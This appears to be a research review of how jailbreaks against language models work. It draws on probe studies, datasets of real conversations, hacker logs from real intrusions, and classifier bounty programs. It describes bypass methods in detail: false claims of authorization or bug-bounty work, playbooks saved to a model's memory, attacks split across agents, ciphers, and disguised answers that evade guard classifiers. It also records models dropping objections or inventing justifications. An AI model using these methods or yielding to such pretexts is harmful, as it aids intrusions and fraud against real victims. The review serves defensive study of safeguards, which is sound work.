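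A probe could distinguish verse from prose 98.5% of the time, but probes that predicted whether an answer would be unsafe were right only about 66% of the time within either format. The model therefore clearly processes verse and prose differently, but the difference is of little help in predicting which poems will succeed as jailbreaks. Attention to punctuation was among the strongest clues to the format, so the first probe may have relied largely on the poems' layout. The study covered only attention, and the researchers think much of the computation relevant to safety happens elsewhere in the model.

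*What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (Kirch, Weisser and colleagues, 2025) is the widest search for shared features, covering 35 attack methods. The researchers collected 10,800 jailbreak attempts based on 300 harmful requests and ran them on five small open models. They trained probes to predict whether an attempt would succeed, using only the model's internal state at the end of the prompt, before the model began its answer. When the training data included every type of attack, the probes were more than 80% accurate on three models and at least 70% accurate on the other two.

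To find out whether the attacks shared a recognizable feature, Kirch and colleagues left one successful attack at a time out of the training data and tested the probe on it. Average accuracy on the omitted attacks ranged from 41% to 79%, depending on the model and the type of probe, compared with 50% for guessing. All the averages above 64% came from Ministral 8B, which the researchers describe as lacking safety fine-tuning. On the other four models, probes that worked well on familiar attacks often performed poorly on new ones.

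The most successful attack also differed between models. A persona prompt worked best on Ministral, with a success rate above 90%, and a request framed as an encyclopedia article worked best on Google's Gemma, at 35%. The median success rate across attacks was much lower, between 2% and 26% depending on the model.

The probes had still detected something that affects behavior. Kirch and colleagues used them to alter the models' internal activity while the models responded to 100 plain harmful requests. Shifting the activity in the direction that the best type of probe associated with successful jailbreaks raised average compliance from 21% to 41%, and shifting it the other way lowered compliance to about 5%. The wording of the requests stayed the same, so a model can become more likely to comply without any change in the text's surface complexity.

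These results are evidence against a shared feature simple enough for current probes to find. Kirch and colleagues acknowledge that the results don't rule out a shared feature altogether. A probe can fail on a new attack because it relied on details of the old ones, even if all the attacks share an underlying feature.

Researchers can also look for a common cause in conversations of several messages by following the model's internal state from one message to the next. Husieva and Alvarez (2026) did this in *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, using three automated attacks on three small open models. One attack escalates gradually, another approaches the subject through a network of fictional actors, and the third plans a strategy and then carries it out.

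The researchers compared harmful conversations with harmless ones on matching topics. They subtracted the model's average internal state in the harmless conversations from its average in the harmful ones. The result is a direction in the space of internal states, and a conversation further along it looks more like the harmful group. They then tested how well such directions separated harmful from harmless conversations on requests they hadn't used before.

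The two groups became easier to tell apart as the attack went on, the opposite of what we would expect if these attacks worked by hiding the harm from the model. The signal was strongest when the model had the whole conversation, and it generally weakened when the researchers removed the earlier messages or combined all the messages into one. Husieva and Alvarez suggest that later messages may state the harmful aim more openly. In that case, the model's internal state reflects the harm more clearly when the attack is about to succeed.

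A signal of harm doesn't necessarily lead to a refusal. As a rough stand-in for refusal, Husieva and Alvarez calculated a direction that separated successful attacks from failed ones. It was only weakly related to the direction for harm. The harm directions also differed between the three attacks, particularly for the one that plans ahead, although a direction learned from one attack worked moderately well on the others. The findings are correlations in models of similar size, and the researchers didn't alter the internal states to test whether they caused the answers.

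Together, the probe studies make it unlikely that jailbreaks have a single, simple cause. This agrees with Wei and colleagues' account, which gives two explanations. The attacks might still all exploit one broader weakness, which is that a model's internal signs of harm don't reliably lead it to refuse. If so, disguise would be only one way to exploit it, and an attack could succeed even when both the model's internal state and the text of the prompt clearly indicate harm.

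## Records of real use

Records of real conversations show which attacks people choose to try, whereas in laboratory tests researchers usually choose the attacks. These records can show whether disguised attacks are common and whether plain ones have led to real harm. They rarely show whether a disguise was necessary, because nobody reruns the conversation without it.

### Two million conversations

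In July 2025, Creo and colleagues compared jailbreaks with ordinary chatbot use in six public datasets, which together contain 2,224,629 conversations.

| Dataset | Conversations | Source |
|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 1,000,000 | General public |
| WildChat | 990,372 | General public |
| ShareGPT | 90,665 | ChatGPT users who chose to share their conversations |
| GRT2 | 72,050 | Red-teaming event at the DEF CON hacker conference, 2024 |
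| OASST2 | 65,143 | General public |
| GRT1 | 6,399 | Red-teaming event at DEF CON, 2023 |

The researchers sorted the conversations with software that scores text from 0 to 1 for toxicity, which roughly means insulting, obscene or threatening language. They counted a conversation as a successful jailbreak if both the user's and the model's text scored above 0.5, and as a failed one if only the user's text did. This produced 36,288 successful jailbreaks, 73,941 failed ones and 2,114,400 normal conversations.

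They then sampled up to 10,000 conversations of each kind from each dataset, 103,981 in total, and applied 12 measures of complexity to the users' messages. One measure, closely related to perplexity, was how predictable the text was to a small language model.

With more than 250,000 user messages, even a trivial difference would be statistically significant. Creo and colleagues therefore looked at the size of each difference, using a statistic called Cliff's delta. Imagine repeatedly drawing one jailbreak message and one normal message at random and comparing their lengths. Cliff's delta is then:

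δ = (share of pairs in which the jailbreak message is longer) − (share in which the normal message is longer)

A δ of 1 means every jailbreak message is longer than every normal one, −1 means the reverse, and 0 means neither kind tends to be longer. If each jailbreak message is paired with each normal one, the jailbreak message is longer in (1 + δ)/2 of the pairs, ignoring ties. The researchers treated any δ between −0.15 and 0.15 as negligible.

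The researchers compared successful jailbreaks, failed jailbreaks and normal conversations with each other on all 12 measures, making 36 comparisons. The difference was negligible in 33 of them, including all those for predictability. The other three differences were small, and all were between successful jailbreaks and normal conversations.

| Measure | Cliff's delta | Result for a random pair, ignoring ties |
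|---|---|---|
| Length in words | 0.20 | Jailbreak message is longer 60% of the time |
| Variety of vocabulary | −0.18 | Jailbreak message is less varied 59% of the time |
| Resistance to compression | −0.16 | Jailbreak message is more repetitive 58% of the time |

Someone who always guessed that the longer of two messages was the jailbreak would be right about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The other two differences suggest that jailbreaks are slightly simpler than normal messages, but they may just be side effects of length, because longer texts tend to repeat more words.

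Some differences between datasets were larger than any of these. For conversation length, δ between the two DEF CON events was −0.45, so a randomly chosen conversation from one event was longer than one from the other more than 70% of the time.

Creo and colleagues looked for changes over time in WildChat, the largest dataset with dates. The complexity of users' messages hardly changed (average δ of −0.025). The toxicity of the models' answers fell in June 2023 (δ = −0.217) and mostly stayed lower, which they attribute to updates to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They conclude that the models became safer while the attacks stayed much the same.

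### What a toxicity score misses

The study's main weakness is how it identified jailbreaks. A polite request for help making a weapon would probably have counted as normal, even if the model complied, because it contains no insults or obscenities. So would a request in cipher, which the software couldn't read. The researchers define a jailbreak as any conversation that results in harmful output, yet they counted a conversation as normal when a harmless-looking prompt got a toxic answer. A user who only swore at a chatbot, however, could have counted as a failed jailbreaker.

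Leaving out ciphers and other well-disguised requests makes jailbreaks look simpler than they are, while leaving out polite requests, which resemble normal conversation, makes them look more complex. The first error is the bigger problem. A disguise that hides a request from a human reader will often hide it from a toxicity scorer too, so the study tends to exclude the attacks that would count most strongly against its finding.

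Even a small error rate among the normal conversations could matter. If 50,000 of them were successful jailbreaks, they would make up only about 2% of the normal group but would outnumber the 36,288 successes that the study found.

Cliff's delta can also be small when a minority of jailbreaks are complex. If one jailbreak message in seven were more complex than every normal message, and the rest were just like normal ones, δ would be about 0.14, which the researchers would call negligible. The study is therefore good evidence that a typical toxic request isn't complex, but much weaker evidence that complex jailbreaks are rare.

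### The claim of a ceiling

Creo and colleagues go further and argue that the jailbreaks people write have a practical ceiling on their complexity, perhaps because of linguistic or cognitive limits. They point out that complexity was stable over time and similar in jailbreaking communities and the general public. They also found that none of the measures followed a power law, a distribution in which extreme values are uncommon but still turn up regularly.

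The lack of a power law doesn't show that there is a ceiling. The lognormal distribution, one of the alternatives the researchers tested, has no upper limit either. Some of their measures also have a maximum by definition. For instance, they measured vocabulary variety as the number of different words divided by the total number of words, which can't exceed 1.

Complexity could also have been stable because people stop adding to a prompt once it works, or give up when it doesn't. To show that people's ability was the limit, the researchers would need to find people who tried to write more complex prompts and couldn't. The jailbreaking communities are also less specialized than the label suggests, since most of the conversations the researchers sampled from the DEF CON events and ShareGPT weren't jailbreak attempts.

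A limit on what people can write unaided would matter less if they could copy a complex prompt or have a model write one. Creo and colleagues suggest that academic research may be the only source of truly novel, highly complex jailbreaks, and warn that a published one could spread before developers adapt. People were already copying long role-play prompts that circulated online in 2023.

### Beginners against GPT-3.5

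To find out how people develop jailbreaks, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Listen To Me*, asked 92 people who had used ChatGPT before to get GPT-3.5 to write a believable fake news story in as much detail as possible. The researchers classed the half who rated their knowledge of jailbreaking at 5 or lower out of 10 as novices, and the other half as experts. Participants could try as often as they liked, and half of each group could ask ChatGPT to help them write the prompts. Human annotators scored the answers from 0 for a refusal to 3 for a detailed response.

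Thirty-nine of the 46 novices and 11 of the 46 experts tried asking directly, and the model refused every time. Twenty-one novices then made small changes, such as telling the model to override its restrictions, but these failed too.

Giving a false reason for the request was often enough to get an answer. Some novices claimed to need the fake story to protect people, a type of excuse the researchers hadn't seen before. Everyone who tried this got at least one detailed answer. These attacks were plain, since the request for a fake story was still visible. Most of the experts imitated well-known jailbreak prompts, while the novices' ideas were more varied.

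The experts did better overall, and some novices got nothing but refusals. Yu and colleagues found no statistically significant benefit from ChatGPT's help (p = 0.12), although with 46 people on each side of the comparison they could have missed a modest one. Seven participants knew that complexity might help. In several attempts, participants asked ChatGPT to make a prompt much more complex, and at least one of the resulting prompts worked. These participants didn't have to write the complex version themselves, which is a problem for the idea of a ceiling.

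Yu and colleagues then built a program that rewrote 766 of the participants' failed prompts. It made them more insistent, obscured sensitive content and asked for more detail, with up to 100 rounds per prompt. Eventually 729 worked, and the 37 that failed were short, simple prompts from the participants' early direct attempts. Some of the improvement probably came from having so many tries.

The researchers also tested 448 jailbreak prompts they had collected online. Longer prompts succeeded somewhat more often on ChatGPT (correlation 0.21, p < 0.001), but length accounted for only about 4% of the variation in success. Xinyue Shen and colleagues' test of far fewer prompts had left it unclear whether length helped.

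Short prompts could do nearly as well as long ones. Across GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and PaLM 2, prompts that claimed an innocent purpose, such as research, averaged 40 words and avoided a refusal 21% of the time. Role-play prompts averaged 253 words and avoided a refusal 24% of the time. However, the first group contained only ten prompts, and the researchers counted any answer that wasn't a refusal as a success, even if it was uninformative.

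The user study shows that beginners could jailbreak GPT-3.5, a popular model, without technical knowledge. But the study used only one fairly mild request, and GPT-3.5 was much easier to jailbreak than today's leading models.

### Hackers' own prompt logs

Criminals have more at stake than volunteers with a fake news story. *Keep going bro, you've got this* (August 2026), by Cisco's threat research group Talos, describes how some of them used AI to write malicious software, run scams and break into computer systems. Coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor log the user's prompts. The hackers had accidentally exposed their logs online, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026).

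The Talos researchers found no sophisticated encoding in the logs. Most of the time, the user claimed to have permission and the model complied. Some users said they owned the equipment they wanted to attack. Others said they were working for a bug bounty (a reward an organization pays for finding flaws in its systems) or playing capture the flag (a hacking practice competition).

These claims work because security professionals make many of the same requests. A company might hire someone to attack its website to find weaknesses, so whether a request is harmful can depend on who owns the site. Often the model can rely only on what the user says about ownership. A lie about it can be short and clearly written, and a reader couldn't detect it from the wording alone.

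Talos also found what appeared to be a legitimate researcher working on a real bug bounty. This person's instructions listed which systems were in scope, which tests to avoid and how much each type of flaw was worth. The instructions were far more elaborate than a criminal's one-line claim to own a server, so a filter that blocks long or intricate prompts could stop the researcher but not the criminal.

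Models sometimes dropped their objections when a user supplied a new claim. In one log, a user wanted to send emails to tens of millions of addresses to find out which still worked. The model objected that the recipients hadn't signed up and called the plan "phishing-adjacent". The user then claimed that the addresses belonged to former members of his own website. The model accepted this and invented an explanation for the names of the address lists, even though those names suggested that the lists came from other companies.

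Other models objected only after they had helped. One user asked for a tool to test his home network's defenses against denial-of-service attacks, which overwhelm a target with traffic. The model asked some questions and built a basic tool. It began to object when his later requests suggested that he controlled nearly 2,000 Android televisions, which he claimed were his own virtual machines.

Some attackers used more elaborate methods, although their text was still readable. A fraudster who appeared to be a Russian speaker saved a claim to the model's long-term memory that he had permission to attack all his targets. The claim then applied to every later session. Other attackers split harmful projects across several sessions.

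The most organized example was a hacking system called Hephaestus, which divided its attacks among more than a dozen AI agents, each with a narrow job. Its instructions used neutral verbs instead of openly aggressive ones. No agent was given the whole plan, and Talos found little or no sign that the models refused. The system was complex, though each request may have looked simple, so measuring prompts one at a time wouldn't reveal its complexity.

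The Talos researchers say the models' safeguards "accomplished little" when they engaged, but some of their examples are more mixed. One Spanish-speaking attacker created an elaborate persona for an AI agent, with memory and written instructions, but the model still refused to help find flaws in an app. After trying for a long time to persuade it, the attacker switched to an uncensored model, which did the work without a jailbreak.

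In another set of 64 sessions, mostly directed at Brazilian websites, the model refused to run an exploit against a live site without written authorization and declined to create a form for stealing passwords. In other conversations, a short claim to own the site was enough to get help with similar attacks. The model also required proof of permission from several novices who said they were hunting for bugs, though repeating the claim sometimes worked.

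Talos doesn't report how many attackers there were or how often each method failed, so its findings aren't success rates. Cisco's commercial interest is also a reason for caution. Even so, the logs are strong evidence that attackers can get useful help with real crimes without disguising the text.

### The intrusion into Mexican government networks

The best-documented single case is an attack on Mexican government agencies. The Israeli security company Gambit Security discovered it through conversations the hacker had left publicly accessible. Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* reported in February 2026 that the attack had begun in December and lasted about a month. Gambit later found that it had continued until mid-February and affected nine agencies, according to Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government*.

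The hacker wrote to Claude in Spanish and claimed to be working for a bug bounty. Claude objected when the hacker also told it to erase the traces of its work. "Specific instructions about deleting logs and hiding history are red flags," it replied, adding that a real bug hunter would need to document the work.

Claims Journal reports that the hacker then stopped arguing and gave Claude a detailed written playbook, which got past its safeguards. SOCRadar's *Claude Code & ChatGPT Used to Steal Millions of Records* (2026), a security company's summary of Gambit's technical report, calls the playbook a large cheat sheet for penetration testing (attacking a system with permission to find its flaws). The hacker had Claude save the playbook so that it would affect later sessions. About 40 minutes after Claude's initial refusal, the hacker was running code on a server at Mexico's federal tax authority.

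The hacker kept going after refusals, but also switched from conversation to a document, added technical detail and turned the material into lasting instructions. Any of these changes could have made the jailbreak work, although an Anthropic representative described it as the result of continuous probing. The case therefore differs from Cisco's five-turn test, which used gradual steering.

The attack also doesn't fit neatly as either simple or complex. The playbook was long, and SOCRadar says the hacker had prepared prompts in advance. But penetration-testing guides are ordinary documents in the security industry, and someone reading this one would see that it was about breaking into computers. In that sense the attack was long but not disguised, although the hacker falsely claimed that the work was authorized.

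The jailbreak only partly disabled Claude's safeguards. Eyal Sela, Gambit's director of threat intelligence, wrote in the technical report that Claude continued to question whether the work was legitimate, ask for evidence of authorization and refuse to create certain tools. The hacker sent 1,088 prompts over 34 sessions, which led to 5,317 commands. Because Claude accepted some requests and rejected others throughout, counting the whole campaign as a single jailbreak would be misleading.

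The hacker also used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to analyze data from 305 of the tax authority's servers, which produced 2,597 reports. OpenAI said that its tools had refused the hacker's attempts to violate its policies. Both accounts could be right if the model refused openly malicious requests but treated the analysis as routine work, because a list of a server's programs and settings looks much the same whoever submits it.

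The tax authority and the national electoral institute dismissed the reported breaches, according to SC Media, and the Jalisco state government denied that hackers had entered its network. Gambit had a commercial reason to publicize the case, since it released its first findings on the day it announced $61 million in funding.

The evidence that Claude helped is stronger. Anthropic investigated Gambit's claims and banned the accounts involved. A second security company, Dragos, analyzed more than 350 files from the attack on a water utility in Monterrey. It reports in *AI in the Breach* that Claude did most of the technical work, including writing a 17,000-line program. Claude also identified a possible route to the utility's industrial equipment, but the attempt to break in there failed. Dragos worked with Gambit on the investigation, so its analysis isn't fully independent.

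### Reports from AI companies

AI companies can see attacks that never become public. In a November 2025 threat report, Google said that hackers had posed as students in capture-the-flag competitions and as cybersecurity researchers to get information that Gemini would otherwise have withheld.

One of these cases is close to a comparison of the same request with and without a cover story. A hacker asked Gemini to find weaknesses in a system that someone had already broken into, and Gemini replied that a detailed answer wouldn't be safe. When the hacker asked again, claiming to be a competition participant, Gemini gave useful information. Google reports that the hacker kept using this excuse for several weeks, for phishing and other purposes. iTnews' *State-sponsored threat actors abuse Gemini AI, Google says* reports that the hacker had links to China and that an Iranian group posed as university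 students.

One refusal followed by one success doesn't prove that the excuse caused the success, because the same request might have worked on a second try without it. Repeated use is better evidence, since a hacker who kept adding the same line for weeks presumably found that it worked, or at least believed so.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers a wider range of crimes, including cyberattacks, fraud, surveillance and biological misuse, in operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* notes that the cases involved the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The only case involving the more capable Fable or Mythos models was one of distillation, which means using a model's answers to train another model.

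This could mean that the newer models are harder to misuse, that fewer people had access to them, or that the cheaper models were good enough for the attackers' purposes. To tell these explanations apart, Anthropic would need to compare how often people tried to misuse each model and how often they succeeded.

### Which attackers the records miss

Each kind of record leaves out different people. The public datasets mostly contain conversations from ordinary users and volunteers, and someone planning a serious crime has a good reason not to share theirs. Talos and Gambit found people who had left their logs exposed, so careful attackers are likely to be underrepresented. These careless attackers weren't necessarily unskilled, since some of the hackers Talos studied had built sophisticated systems.

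Companies can only report the misuse they detect. If a cipher hides a request from the model's monitors as well as from its refusal training, successful cipher attacks will be missing from the reports, and plain attacks will look more common than they are. The bias could also go the other way, because encoded text is easy to notice, whereas a convincing false claim of permission may look like legitimate work and never lead to a ban.

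Companies also choose which cases to publish. For a study of hacking methods, Anthropic examined 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It left out banned accounts that lacked enough detail to assess the attackers' techniques, so an attacker who asked one or two questions and left would be less likely to be included. Individual case studies probably favor large operations, such as the extortion campaign against at least 17 organizations that Anthropic (2025) described.

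People who don't need jailbreaks are also missing from commercial chatbot records. An attacker with an uncensored model can just ask for help, as the Spanish-speaking hacker in the Talos logs eventually did. If determined attackers take their difficult requests to such models when a commercial one refuses, commercial records will contain few long attempts to get past strong safeguards. This would partly explain why the jailbreaks in those records look simple.

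Most of the detailed incidents also involve hacking, where a false professional purpose is unusually convincing because thousands of people break into computer systems as part of their jobs. A model that refused them all would be much less useful. Far fewer people have a legitimate need for instructions to make a biological weapon, so a developer can train a model to refuse almost everyone who asks. A one-line claim of permission that works for a hacking request may fail for a bioweapons request, and an attacker might have to try something more elaborate.

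## Paid attempts to break guarded systems, and what disguise costs

Anthropic and OpenAI pay people to attack models that have extra safeguards against requests about weapons. The payments give skilled attackers a reason to use whatever works, and a one-line claim of permission probably isn't enough on these subjects. Most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic because OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* requires participants to keep their prompts and results secret.

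### Classifiers trained on written rules

Guard classifiers are separate models that can screen both the prompts a chatbot receives and its answers for harmful content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic builds them, starting from a list of rules in ordinary language called a constitution. For example, the rules on chemical weapons permit explanations of high-school chemistry but forbid help with purifying restricted chemicals.

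A model without safety training then writes harmful and harmless prompts and answers that fit the rules. Other programs translate and paraphrase these examples and rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks, keeping their meaning. The classifier therefore trains on the same forbidden request in many forms, which should make it respond to the subject more than the wording. If a new danger appears, the developer can change the rules and generate new examples.

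The original system had one classifier for prompts and another for answers. After every token the model wrote, the answer classifier estimated whether the complete answer would be harmful, and it cut the answer off if the estimate got too high.

An attacker facing this system must get the model to comply and also get past two classifiers. The prompt must look harmless to one classifier but still make sense to the model, and the answer must look harmless to the other but still be useful to the attacker. Many-shot prompts and optimized suffixes can make a model comply, but they don't hide the harmful question or answer from the classifiers. A cipher can hide both, but Sharma and colleagues also trained the prompt classifier to block attempts to set up a code.

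### The first bounty

In its first test of the system, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack Claude 3.5 Sonnet, guarded by prototype classifiers. Their task was to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues count 183 participants as active and estimate that the attacks took about 4,700 hours, with a plausible range of 3,200 to 7,400.

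The top prize required a universal jailbreak because someone without expertise would need reliable help with many steps to make a weapon. If a process has ten steps and an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer about each one, the chance of getting detailed answers about all ten is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. This calculation unrealistically assumes that the steps are independent and equally difficult. The researchers' own model makes the same assumption, though it also allows for partial answers.

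To score the answers, the researchers asked a model without safeguards the questions and made a checklist of the key information in its replies. A participant's answer counted as a success if it earned at least half as many points as the unguarded model's average answer.

None of the 113 reports participants submitted answered all ten questions, although nine answered more than six. Under a stricter standard, which required about as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report answered more than five. One report had seemed to succeed completely, but only because a software error let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer.

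The participants tried ciphers, role-play, gradual escalation, splitting and text hidden in images. But the two leading strategies in the most serious reports were rewording harmful questions to seem innocent and getting the model to give long answers, since a rambling answer could score points on the checklist just by covering more ground. None of the successful attacks used many-shot prompting or the best-known universal jailbreaks.

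Sharma and colleagues think both strategies mainly exploited the grading, so this result may be weaker evidence for plain attacks than it appears. They believe many of the high-scoring answers were much less helpful than the unguarded model's.

A follow-up test supports that view. The researchers sent a random sample of the bounty prompts to several versions of the model. Even a version with no safety training gave a sufficiently detailed answer only about 16% of the time. The rate fell to 14% with ordinary safety training, 2% with the prompt classifier added, and 0.5% with both classifiers added.

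The 16% is surprisingly low for a model with no training to refuse. The researchers suggest that participants had changed the meaning of the questions to get past the safeguards, so even a full answer no longer gave the forbidden information. Some of the prompts may also have been trial messages. Plain rewording can therefore make an attack less useful, since the answer to a question that sounds innocent enough to pass may not contain what the attacker needs.

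### Blocking harmless requests

The prototype was too strict for a real product, refusing about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site. The bounty therefore showed that classifiers could stop skilled attackers if the developer accepted many false alarms, but not that a usable system could.

Sharma and colleagues then built a version with better training data and different thresholds, aimed only at chemical weapons. It increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. It cut the success rate of automatically generated jailbreak prompts from 86% to under 5%. A similar version with the bounty's broader rules refused about 1.74% of ordinary traffic. These tests used fixed sets of prompts, so nobody was adapting their attacks to the new classifiers.

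A developer can still choose to block more harmless requests in exchange for more protection. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a deliberate "safety margin" in the model's cybersecurity classifiers, which block many requests that are probably harmless. A jailbreak that gets only slightly past the classifiers therefore unlocks help only with these low-risk requests.

In June 2026, Amazon researchers found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the method in over 99% of cases, but it also flags harmless coding requests more often.

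These classifiers also make a false one-line claim of permission, which often worked in the hackers' logs, less useful. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups according to what the user wants done, from prohibited work such as writing malware to harmless work such as debugging. It aims to block penetration testing and bug bounty work on Fable 5, even though professionals do both, until it has better ways to limit access to known users. Until then, honest researchers with real contracts can't get this help either.

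### A public challenge

In February 2025, Anthropic let anyone attack a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet for a week. The challenge had eight questions about chemical weapons, and the company added cash prizes after it began. Anthropic's web page *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people got past at least one question. They spent about 3,700 hours in total.

Nobody got past all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. One of them used a universal jailbreak. Another used a nearly universal one, but had to give the model parts of the answer to the last question.

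Disguise was much more prominent here than in the bounty's best reports. Anthropic lists ciphers and encodings, role-play, replacing dangerous words with harmless ones, and prompt injection among the most successful strategies. Prompt injection generally means inserting text made to look like instructions from someone other than the user. The ciphers were meant to get past the answer classifier.

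The two events used different questions, classifiers and grading, so they don't allow a fair comparison of plain and disguised attacks. Anthropic doesn't say how often each strategy succeeded. Participants had an advantage over a real attacker, since they got automated feedback on whether each answer was detailed enough. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal use it could have updated them when it noticed a successful attack.

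### Judging the prompt and the answer together

In January 2026, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues) reported two general weaknesses that further attacks on the older system had exposed. Attackers could split a request into harmless-looking pieces, scatter them through a longer text and have the model reassemble them. They could also get the model to disguise its answer, for example with metaphors or substitute names for chemicals.

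Both attacks used disguise and exploited the separation between the classifiers. A coded answer can look harmless to a classifier that checks only answers, because the key to the code is in the prompt. A prompt full of fragments can look harmless until the model assembles them.

The researchers replaced the two classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which judges the answer together with the prompt. They expected this to help with split requests too, because the model often reassembles the pieces in ways that resemble the ciphers in the classifier's training data.

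The researchers tested the old and new systems in another bounty with eight questions about weapons. They counted an attack as a serious weakness if it drew out answers to more than five of the questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The table also includes two systems they built later, which need less compute and judge the prompt and the answer together.

| System | Serious weaknesses | Attack queries | Computing cost compared with older system | Ordinary traffic refused |
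|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older system, separate classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one for suspicious exchanges | 5 | 569,000 | 28% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier for suspicious exchanges | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

Per query, the exchange classifier had fewer than half as many serious weaknesses as the older system. But there were so few weaknesses that luck could explain the difference. If both systems had been equally vulnerable, a result at least this favorable to the exchange classifier would have occurred about a quarter of the time.

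Together, the three newer systems had eight serious weaknesses in 993,000 queries. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 5% of the time, so the combined result is stronger evidence that judging both sides of a conversation helps. The comparison is still rough, because some of the classifiers used newer models and Anthropic changed the questions and prizes for at least one of the tests.

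At first, the exchange classifier also took participants longer to break. Four attacks got the older system to answer all eight questions in at least half the unguarded model's detail, and the participants who found them reported an average of 27 hours of work. Only one attack did this against the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours.

The system that needs the least computation uses a probe to check the model's internal state for signs of harm while it writes. The probe adds very little computation because it reuses calculations the model has already done. It sent about 5.5% of ordinary traffic to the more compute-intensive classifier for a second check. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* argues that a model's internal state is much harder for an attacker to manipulate than its final answer. In more than 1,700 hours of attacks on this system, participants found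 one serious weakness and no universal jailbreak.

A universal jailbreak may exist even if nobody wins the bounty. Cunningham and colleagues note that expert attackers outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the two-classifier system in the table's third row, although this took substantial effort and automated tools. Bounty participants had sent that system 569,000 queries without finding an attack that matched an unguarded model's detail on every question.

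### The jailbreak tax

A useful jailbreak has to get past the classifier and still get a good answer from the model. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 hard but harmless science questions, using two attacks that split the request and disguised the answer. The model's accuracy fell from 74% to 32% with one attack and to 49% with the other, a loss called the jailbreak tax.

In 2024, Souly and colleagues tested 37 jailbreaks on GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and a large Llama model. Most of the jailbreaks produced poor answers to the 313 harmful requests. The best ones had another model rewrite the request or argue for it in readable language. An attacker who could pick the best of the 37 for each request would have averaged at least 0.95 out of 1 on every model.

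A jailbroken model could answer poorly because of its refusal training or because the jailbreak made it less capable. To separate the two, Souly and colleagues tested the same jailbreaks on Dolphin, an open model trained not to refuse, and on GPT-4o with 171 harmless exam questions. In both tests, the jailbreaks that best prevented refusals tended to lower the quality of the answers.

Part of that pattern may come from the phrase-scanning judge used to measure refusals, which counts a garbled answer as compliance. A jailbreak that confused a model would then seem good at preventing refusals and would also lower the quality of the model's answers.

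Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided the problem of judging harmful answers by using questions with known answers. They trained or instructed models to refuse harmless questions about biology and math, used jailbreaks to get answers anyway, and checked whether the answers were right. They defined the tax as:

jailbreak tax = (baseline accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / baseline accuracy

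The baseline is the model's accuracy before the researchers taught it to refuse. The jailbroken accuracy includes only questions the model answered, so refusals don't count as errors. If a model normally gets 80% of the questions right and 60% of its jailbroken answers are right, the tax is 25%.

The loss of accuracy varied widely across eight types of attack, reaching 92% at worst. PAIR, an attack in which another model keeps rewriting the prompt using methods such as emotional appeals and fiction, caused one of the largest losses. It cut a large Llama model's accuracy on school math problems from about 94% to 8%, a relative drop of 91%. Many-shot prompting had little effect on accuracy, even though its prompts were very long.

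Disguise alone doesn't explain the drop in answer quality in these results, since PAIR's prompts are usually readable. Souly and colleagues had rated PAIR among the most effective methods, which is compatible with these results because their grader scored how specific and convincing an answer was, not whether it was correct. A rewritten request can produce a detailed, confident answer that is wrong. Testing on math may also exaggerate the drop, since losing one number from a question can ruin the answer.

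Nikolić and colleagues found no clear link between how often a jailbreak worked and how much it reduced the model's accuracy. They also tested a model's real safeguards by rewording math problems to appear to involve subjects such as bombs or drug trafficking. PAIR and a related attack got Claude 3.5 Haiku to answer more than 99% of these problems, yet some jailbreaks lowered its accuracy by up to 26%. An attack can therefore get a model to answer almost every time and still often give the attacker wrong information.

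### Stronger models lose less

The jailbreak tax was about the same for larger and smaller models in tests by Nikolić and colleagues, which used Llama models from 2024. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, a May 2026 Anthropic study by Zhu, Wang and colleagues, found the opposite on newer models. It tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models. Nineteen of the jailbreaks were ciphers, and experienced attackers had developed most of the 28 against deployed safeguards.

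The researchers measured accuracy on five sets of biology and science questions, with and without each jailbreak. They tried ten ways of asking for the answer and kept the best result, as a determined attacker might. With the jailbreaks, Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost an average of 33.1% of its normal accuracy. Opus 4.6, the strongest, lost only 7.7% on average at maximum reasoning.

Better decoding probably explains much of the difference. In a check of three models, successfully decoding a cipher correlated strongly with answering correctly (0.79), and Opus 4.5 could read several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 couldn't. This might also explain why Nikolić and colleagues saw no benefit from larger models, since their attacks included translation, rewriting and suffixes but no ciphers.

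If this trend continues, attackers will lose less answer quality when they disguise their requests, as *Jailbreak-Tuning* warned. Zhu and colleagues recommend that developers stop relying on this loss to limit the harm from jailbreaks.

Across all the models, though, jailbreaks still reduced normal accuracy by 21.8% on the questions that needed the most reasoning and by 12.0% on those that needed the least. In a preliminary test on a task with many steps, a version of Opus 4.6 without safety training lost an average of 40% of its performance. The loss may be almost nothing for an attacker who wants a fact, but it could be large for one who wants help with a long project.

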